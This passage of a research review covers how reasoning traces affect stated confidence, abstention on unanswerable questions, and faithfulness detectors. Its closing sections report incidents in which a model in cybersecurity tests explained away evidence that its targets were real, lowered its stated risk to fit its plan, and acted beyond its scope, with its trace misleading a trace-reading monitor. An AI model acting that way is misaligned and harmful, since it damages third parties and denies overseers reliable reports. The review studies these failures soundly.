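| Original trace | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Trace with the answer masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Trace with random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On OK-VQA, hiding the answer brought the ranking almost back to its level without reasoning. Since the answers were the same in the last three rows, a change in accuracy can't explain the difference. This is strong evidence that mentioning the answer inflates its probability.

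The effect was much weaker on MathVista. A likely reason is that a number often follows from the equation before it, so hiding the number doesn't hide the conclusion. Masking random tokens also made the ranking worse there, which suggests that the gaps themselves worsened it somewhat.

Other results support the same mechanism. Confidence was lower after longer traces, so length can't be what raises it. Answers that the trace mentioned more often had higher probability, even when they were wrong. On MathVista, the probability of the final answer rose at almost the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong.

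Adding the same amount to every confidence wouldn't change the ranking, but probabilities can't exceed 1. Suppose a right answer starts at 0.8 and a wrong one at 0.5. If reasoning raises both to about 0.99, small accidental differences determine which ranks higher.

Welch and colleagues also repeatedly asked the model to reason and answer again, with all its earlier attempts still in the conversation. After one round, the model already assigned its answer a probability close to 1. An agent that repeatedly checks its own work in one long conversation could have the same problem, since an earlier answer in the context makes the next one easy to predict. Starting each check in a new conversation should avoid this.

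### Longer reasoning and a second look

If some reasoning improves stated confidence, more reasoning might improve it further. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* on four models from late 2024 and early 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. The questions ranged from school science to GPQA and SimpleQA.

The models' stated confidence was typically above 85%, even when they were wrong. Their expected calibration error (ECE) was low on easy datasets and high on hard ones. For Gemini, the correlation between accuracy and ECE across datasets was −1, as one would expect if its stated confidence were about equally high on every dataset. Claude's correlation was weaker, at −0.69.

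Mei and colleagues then ran Claude and o3-mini with low, medium and high amounts of reasoning. They conclude in the abstract that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident, but ECE improved on average across all datasets. On GPQA, going from low to high reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. If these are percentage points and the models were overconfident throughout, average confidence must have risen by about 5 points, roughly half as much as accuracy.

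On SimpleQA, by contrast, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE got worse. More reasoning can apparently make a guess about an obscure fact look better supported. The effect was clearest on questions that a model answered wrongly at every level of reasoning. Accuracy on these is zero, so ECE equals average confidence, which rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude.

This shows that confidence can grow without the answer improving. It doesn't show that confidence became less informative, because confidence in right answers might have grown more. Mei and colleagues didn't report AUROC or compare against non-reasoning models.

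They also gave each trace to a fresh copy of the model and asked how likely the trace's answer was to be right. A neutral request slightly worsened average calibration. Asking the model to look for flaws usually improved it, most of all on SimpleQA. The benefit came from DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, while Claude became more overconfident and rated almost twice as many answers at 90% to 95% confidence. Developers would therefore have to test this kind of review on each model before relying on it.

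### Calibration at the frontier

Most of this evidence comes from small open models or from commercial models that are now old. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* provides figures for more recent ones. It contains 2,500 expert-level questions with definite answers, and each model states its confidence along with its answer. The leaderboard uses root-mean-square calibration error, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does:

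$$\mathrm{RMS}=\sqrt{\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}.$$

With the same bins, this is never smaller than ECE. For comparison, a model that always reports 100% confidence would have an error equal to the share of questions it gets wrong.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked entry | 54.8% | 39 | 45.2 |
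| Second-ranked entry | 46.5% | 20 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 53.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 55.7 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 40.6% | 50 | 59.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 63.8 |

Models have clearly improved since the exam first appeared, when their accuracies were below 10% and their calibration errors above 80%, but much of the improvement comes from better answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and the highest-ranked entry were both only slightly better calibrated than a model that always claims certainty.

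The second-ranked entry and Gemini have almost the same accuracy, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51, respectively. So neither hard questions nor a given level of ability makes severe overconfidence unavoidable. The difference probably has to do with how the developers trained the models, although the leaderboard can't show this.

These figures likely exaggerate how overconfident the models are in ordinary use. Contributors had to submit questions that several leading models failed, which favours questions with a tempting wrong answer. Some of the official answers are wrong, so a model can be penalised for a confident, correct answer. Scale Labs now refers readers to a revised version of the exam for when models reach the score limit these errors impose. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models than those in the table.

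The leaderboard shows that strong models are still overconfident, but not whether their reasoning traces cause this, because it doesn't report results for the same models without reasoning. It also doesn't report how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Signals, subjects and shift

Most of the apparent conflict disappears when we distinguish stated confidence from token probability. Welch and colleagues showed the inflation of token probability with images, but the mechanism does not require images. Token probability also performed far worse than agreement in Zollo and colleagues' tests on text.

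The results for self-reported confidence are harder to reconcile. It improved in Yoon and colleagues' tests but got worse on all four datasets for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Part of the difference may come from how the models were asked for their confidence. Yoon and colleagues had models choose among ten labels, while Welch and colleagues asked whether the answer was right and used the probability of "yes" relative to "no". If the model reasons before replying, it may settle on "yes" before writing the word, which would inflate this probability just as settling on an answer inflates the answer's probability.

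Model size may matter as well. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning improves calibration more in larger models, and their model had four times as many parameters. The subject also matters. In Welch and colleagues' tests, the instruction to reason helped self-reported confidence most often on visual mathematics and never on pet breeds. No study has varied the wording, the size and the subject separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

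None of these three studies tested distribution shift by comparing familiar questions with unfamiliar ones, though some of the subjects they used may have been far from the models' training data. Finlay and colleagues did make that comparison. Their larger model's confidence on new subjects fell during reasoning, and it fell further when the model's answer was wrong. Reasoning can therefore make stated confidence both lower and more informative under shift, at least in a model trained to state its confidence before and after reasoning.

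In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer factual multiple-choice questions correctly. On questions close to the training data, the trained confidence followed the models' actual accuracy. In other domains, it followed how strongly a model favoured one option over the others. The models learned to track this preference early in training and continued to do so on new datasets. They learned to track accuracy later in training, and could do so only on questions close to the training data.

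On an unfamiliar subject, then, a model that almost always picks the same wrong option would state high confidence in it. These models gave their confidence before answering, so it is still unclear whether a reasoning trace would help them detect such errors. If it doesn't, stated confidence under shift is mainly an estimate of agreement among sampled answers that takes little compute, and both signals miss the same errors. Averaging them worked well in Del and colleagues' tests, but it would then add less on unfamiliar questions, where a second source of evidence is most needed.

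## Do models act on the doubts they write down?

Even a good confidence score helps only if something acts on it. In selective prediction, separate software does this, but a model working alone has to act on its own doubts. Its reasoning trace helps with an unusual input only if the model detects the problem (for instance, that a question lacks a necessary number), carries that doubt forward in its text or hidden states, and changes its answer as a result.

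With $N$ for noticing, $W$ for writing the doubt down or otherwise representing it, and $A$ for acting on it, the chance that all three happen is

$$P(N,W,A)=P(N)\,P(W\mid N)\,P(A\mid N,W).$$

If these probabilities are 90%, 80% and 30%, the model adapts in only 22% of cases. Noticing every time would raise this to 24%, while doubling the chance of acting on a doubt would raise it to 43%. The final answers alone don't show which of the three steps failed.

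Most of the evidence comes from unanswerable questions, where the right response is to say that no definite answer is possible. These questions are usually unlike a model's reinforcement-learning data, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) requires answers that can be checked automatically.

### Questions without an answer

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, which fall into six overlapping groups:

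- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question assumes something false.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion or experience.
- The context lacks a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine.
- The user's intention is unclear.

Some answers, such as a tax threshold, may be outdated because they have changed. On FreshQA, a dataset of questions whose answers can change, models that answered more questions correctly tended to abstain less often when they should have abstained.

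The benchmark also includes mathematics and science problems with everything before the final question removed. Another language model judged whether each response abstained, with 88% accuracy on a human-labelled sample. Caveats and requests for clarification counted as abstaining. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1-32B, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary chat models they were trained from. Their abstention was worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects their training had emphasized, and they often invented information that the questions left out. Both models had learned by imitating reasoning traces, but reinforcement learning seems to have a similar effect. In Tülu 3, a series of open models with a published version for each training stage, abstention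 got worse after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable questions improved, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. DeepSeek's model showed the same trend, while results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

The researchers then judged the traces along with the final answers. The traces expressed doubt more often than the final answers did, so the models sometimes wrote down a doubt and still gave a definite answer. Counting doubts in the trace also produced more false alarms, especially for s1.1, whose training encouraged it to write "Wait" and criticize its own work. A model that habitually expresses doubt may do so without having noticed what is wrong with a particular question.

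A system prompt describing when not to answer increased abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models, with little loss of precision. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that the prompt fixes the underlying problem, but the increase suggests that some failures occur because the models don't treat abstaining as an acceptable response.

### Recognizing the flaw and answering anyway

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, told five open reasoning models to write "I don't know" if a mathematics problem lacked information. Most of the models still failed to do so on more than half of the unanswerable problems. Sometimes they made up a missing fact, such as a handling charge of $9.99. Other times they kept reasoning until they ran out of tokens, even after noting that a symbol in the problem was undefined.

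To test whether the models had recognized the flaw, the researchers interrupted these failed traces at several points and asked for an answer. In more than half of the traces that never reached a conclusion, the model gave a correct "I don't know" at one of these points. The models could also often explain the flaw when asked why the question was unanswerable, but this is weaker evidence of recognition because asking that way gave away that the question was unanswerable.

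They also trained a linear probe on hidden states from 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. Its accuracy rose during the reasoning trace and mostly exceeded 80% by the end, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe may partly detect signs of the editing that made the problems unanswerable, since its training and test problems both came from the SUM dataset. Even if it does detect unanswerability, the model may not use that information when choosing an answer.

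The intervention is better evidence that the signal is useful. After each segment of reasoning, the probe estimates the chance that the question is unanswerable. If this exceeds a threshold, the system inserts a warning that information may be missing and tells the model to abstain if its reasoning depends on it. The system can also end the trace early. The table shows the results on SUM.

| Model | Abstention before | Abstention after | Accuracy on answerable problems before | Accuracy after |
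|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

Abstention also rose on UMWP, a set of easier word problems, from 30.7% to 54.7% for the weakest model and from 82.3% to 92.7% for the strongest. The warning mattered more than stopping early. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, early stopping without the warning raised abstention on SUM to only 26.1% and made invented answers more common.

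The title's claim that the models "err knowingly" is somewhat too strong. When the researchers interrupted traces that later failed, the models answered "I don't know" less often and with lower confidence than in traces that ended in a correct abstention. In many failures, the model had probably detected the flaw only weakly. The warning may therefore strengthen a weak doubt as well as make the model act on a strong one.

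### Rewarding a model for stopping

If training causes these failures, different training should reduce them. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) first compared models with people in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. The 83 participants in their analysis took about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. Reasoning models tended to write more on unanswerable questions, although they needed at most about the first quarter of the trace to identify the missing information. The reasoning models' abstention on unanswerable questions also lagged further behind their accuracy on answerable ones than it did in the chat versions of the same models.

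The researchers' reward, SURE, penalizes whatever the model writes after that point:

$$R=0.5+0.5\,Z-0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}.$$

Here $Z$ is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention, $n$ is the number of sentences in the trace, and $k$ is the first sentence that identifies missing information. A model that first identifies missing information in sentence 10, continues to sentence 40 and then guesses earns a reward of 0.125. It would earn 0.625 by abstaining after 40 sentences and 0.917 by abstaining after 12.

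A model could also increase its reward by mentioning the gap later. The researchers checked for this and found that the traces became shorter, while the first mention of the gap stayed in about the same place or moved earlier.

Across four models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, SURE made traces 44% shorter on average. Abstention rose by an average of 14.7% according to the paper's abstract, but by 17.5 percentage points according to its results section. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points, compared with 9 points for a reward that only penalized length.

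However, a reward for accuracy alone also improved abstention, with a loss of only 2 points on answerable questions. Like SURE, it gave credit for abstaining correctly. Much of the improvement may therefore come from this credit, and the penalty for unnecessary reasoning may mainly save tokens. This fits with *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026), which argues that rewards for correct outcomes alone discourage models from declining to answer. It cites work by Yin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on school mathematics made models more likely to call tools that weren't available, although the training involved no tools.

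The experiment shows that training can reduce the failure, at least on familiar kinds of question. The test questions were different from the training questions but came from the same two benchmarks. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and the prompt warned that information might be missing. It is still unclear whether a model trained this way would abstain on an unfamiliar kind of flawed question. Training for stated confidence has a similar limitation.

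### When a trace changes course

Doubt can also lead a model to try another approach. Developers of reasoning models have pointed to moments when a model writes "Wait", abandons a failing method and reaches the right answer. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) tested how often such changes help. They trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with reinforcement learning and collected more than a million traces on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. They used GPT-4o to identify the traces in which the model switched strategies.

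Only 6.3% of traces contained such a switch. The smallest model's accuracy was 2.6% on traces with a switch and 16.4% on traces without one, but this comparison is misleading because about five sixths of the switches occurred in Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved either way.

The results for mathematics are more informative. The smallest model was right in 14.4% of traces with a switch and 32.7% without. Part of this gap arises because models switch more often on problems they find hard. Among traces for the same problem, accuracy was 8.3 percentage points lower in those with a switch. This still doesn't prove that switching lowered accuracy, since a model may switch because its current attempt is already failing. The crossword results don't settle the matter because one table shows higher accuracy after a switch and another shows lower accuracy.

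D'Aliberti and Ribeiro found no reliable benefit from spontaneous switching, even when the model was highly uncertain. In the most uncertain fifth of traces, measured by average token entropy, accuracy in mathematics was 7.4 points lower in traces with a switch than in those without. The difference was no longer statistically detectable after they accounted for the problem and other factors.

Prompting the model to reconsider worked better. After each first attempt, the researchers ran the model again with an added message that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. The gains were larger where the first attempt had high entropy. Some of the benefit may come simply from having a second attempt. On crosswords, the gain was only 0.45 points.

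Most of these models had at most 8 billion parameters. Still, the results suggest that it is practical to use software to measure uncertainty and determine when the model should try again. Yoon and colleagues found that adding "Wait" didn't reliably improve calibration, which is compatible with this because a second attempt can correct an answer without making the stated confidence more accurate.

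### Whether the trace shows what drives the answer

A written doubt can't affect the answer if something other than the written reasoning determines that answer. Researchers call a trace faithful if the reasoning it describes produces the answer. For example, suppose a prompt hints that the answer is B. If the hint determines the model's choice but the trace presents a calculation and never mentions the hint, the trace is unfaithful, even if B is correct.

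Faithfulness differs from implicit answer conditioning, in which the trace influences the answer and makes its probability look too high. Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody can directly observe which computation produced an answer. Researchers therefore plant hints, edit traces to see whether the answer changes, or train classifiers on hidden states.

In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) asked whether detectors of unfaithful reasoning still work under distribution shift. They proved that a detector based only on responses to a fixed set of edits can't distinguish two models that respond identically to all of them, even if only one has faithful traces. They also tested six detectors on 14,996 traces built from 750 questions. Some changes to a trace, such as rewording or translating it, should not affect whether a detector judges it faithful.

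The table shows how well each detector separated faithful traces from unfaithful ones and how often its classification changed when it shouldn't have. The last column shows what remains of those changes after subtracting the disagreement between copies of the detector trained from different random starting points.

| Basis of the detector | AUROC, familiar traces | AUROC, new language | Verdicts changed | Part due to shift |
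|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of planted hints | 0.82 | 0.59 | 31.0% | 21.7% |
| Responses to edited traces | 0.85 | 0.57 | 28.0% | 19.6% |
| Hidden states | 0.79 | 0.62 | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| Behaviour and internal signals | 0.78 | 0.60 | 27.0% | 18.9% |
| Stability of attention | 0.77 | 0.48 | 28.2% | 5.0% |
| SIFT | 0.75 | 0.65 | 10.2% | 7.4% |

The detector that did best on familiar traces was among the worst in a new language. For five of the six detectors, about 70% of the changed verdicts were due to the shift. The paper's abstract attributes more than 80% of the instability to random variation between training runs, but the table supports this only for the sixth detector, which is based on attention.

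SIFT, the paper's own method, tracks how hidden states change over the trace. Its training discourages rules that work only in one setting, and it abstains on traces that are too different from its training data. It gave the most stable results but abstained on 51% of traces. On the rest, the guarantee allows an error rate of up to about 25%. When the researchers made SIFT and an average of simpler detectors each classify 70% of traces, the two were statistically indistinguishable.

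Transfer between models was weak too, with an average AUROC of 0.58. That average includes Claude 3 and GPT-4o. The method needs a model's hidden states, which outsiders can't see when they use these two models through a service, so it is unclear how the researchers applied it to them. Anyone relying on such a detector should first test it on the model and type of input they plan to use it with.

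### A model that explained away the evidence

A real case shows how the steps from noticing a problem to acting on it can fail over a long task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines security tests in which the company's models were told they had no internet access. A configuration error had connected them to real systems, so the evidence they saw conflicted with their instructions.

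One model, Claude Mythos 5, could recognize this evidence, but its ability to do so depended heavily on the context it had already built up. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of output on its own, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the test itself, the model clearly described the incoming evidence as real in its trace at only 1% of its actions. It described the evidence as simulated at 72% and didn't address the question at the rest.

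Anthropic then returned to earlier points in the transcript, edited what the model had just seen and let it continue. At one decision point, stronger evidence that the systems were real raised the share of continuations in which the model wrote that they might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside the test environment stayed at about 45%.

An unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet had a much larger effect. The model then never continued by its original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated alternative. A reminder to stay within the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but 40% when it came three turns earlier.

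The model's stated probabilities also shifted to fit its plan. In one exchange, it gave a 5% chance that its target was real. When the researchers asked why it was continuing despite that risk, it called the figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1% or 2%. When the model had admitted that real harm was possible and the researchers challenged it like this, it then claimed certainty 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7% of the time.

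Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) concluded that the company's models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. Anthropic now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model wrote. Its tools for interpreting hidden states gave only weak evidence that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down. The trace was still misleading enough that one type of automated monitor that reads traces would have missed this case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

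### Cases selected for failure

One objection is that these cases came to light because something went wrong. Anthropic found four incidents, and a scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. Most of those transcripts probably didn't involve a comparable situation, so dividing four by 481 million wouldn't give a meaningful failure rate.

A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute provides a less selective count. Mythos 5 took actions beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The problem may never have come up in the other 34 runs, so they don't necessarily show the model noticing it and stopping.

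Selection matters less for the experiments with edited transcripts, because they compare different evidence at the same starting point. But those starting points came from runs that were already going wrong, so the model may have been continuing its earlier behaviour.

Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's July warning that the incidents were not a controlled comparison, and that only the most recent model had recognized a real target and stopped without prompting. That model, an internal research model, had spent about 50,000 tokens considering whether its environment was real and wrongly decided that it was simulated. It later recognized a real company's name and stopped.

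The model may have stopped by luck. When Anthropic reran it from the point of recognition, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in each further block of ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time, but if the chances were closely related, it might never stop.

However, the model stopped every time when the researchers began its next piece of reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and never when the statement said it was simulated. This model's reasoning trace could therefore control its action, but the model rarely reached a firm enough conclusion on its own.

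In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic also found that additional alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate evaluation, which is further evidence that training affects whether models act on their doubts.

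Changing the instructions also helped. In another experiment, the researchers told the internal model it could end the task without penalty if a fault in its environment made the task impossible. When its original target became unavailable, it stopped within four turns every time. At the later point when it was considering whether its environment was real, it stopped within ten turns 40% of the time.
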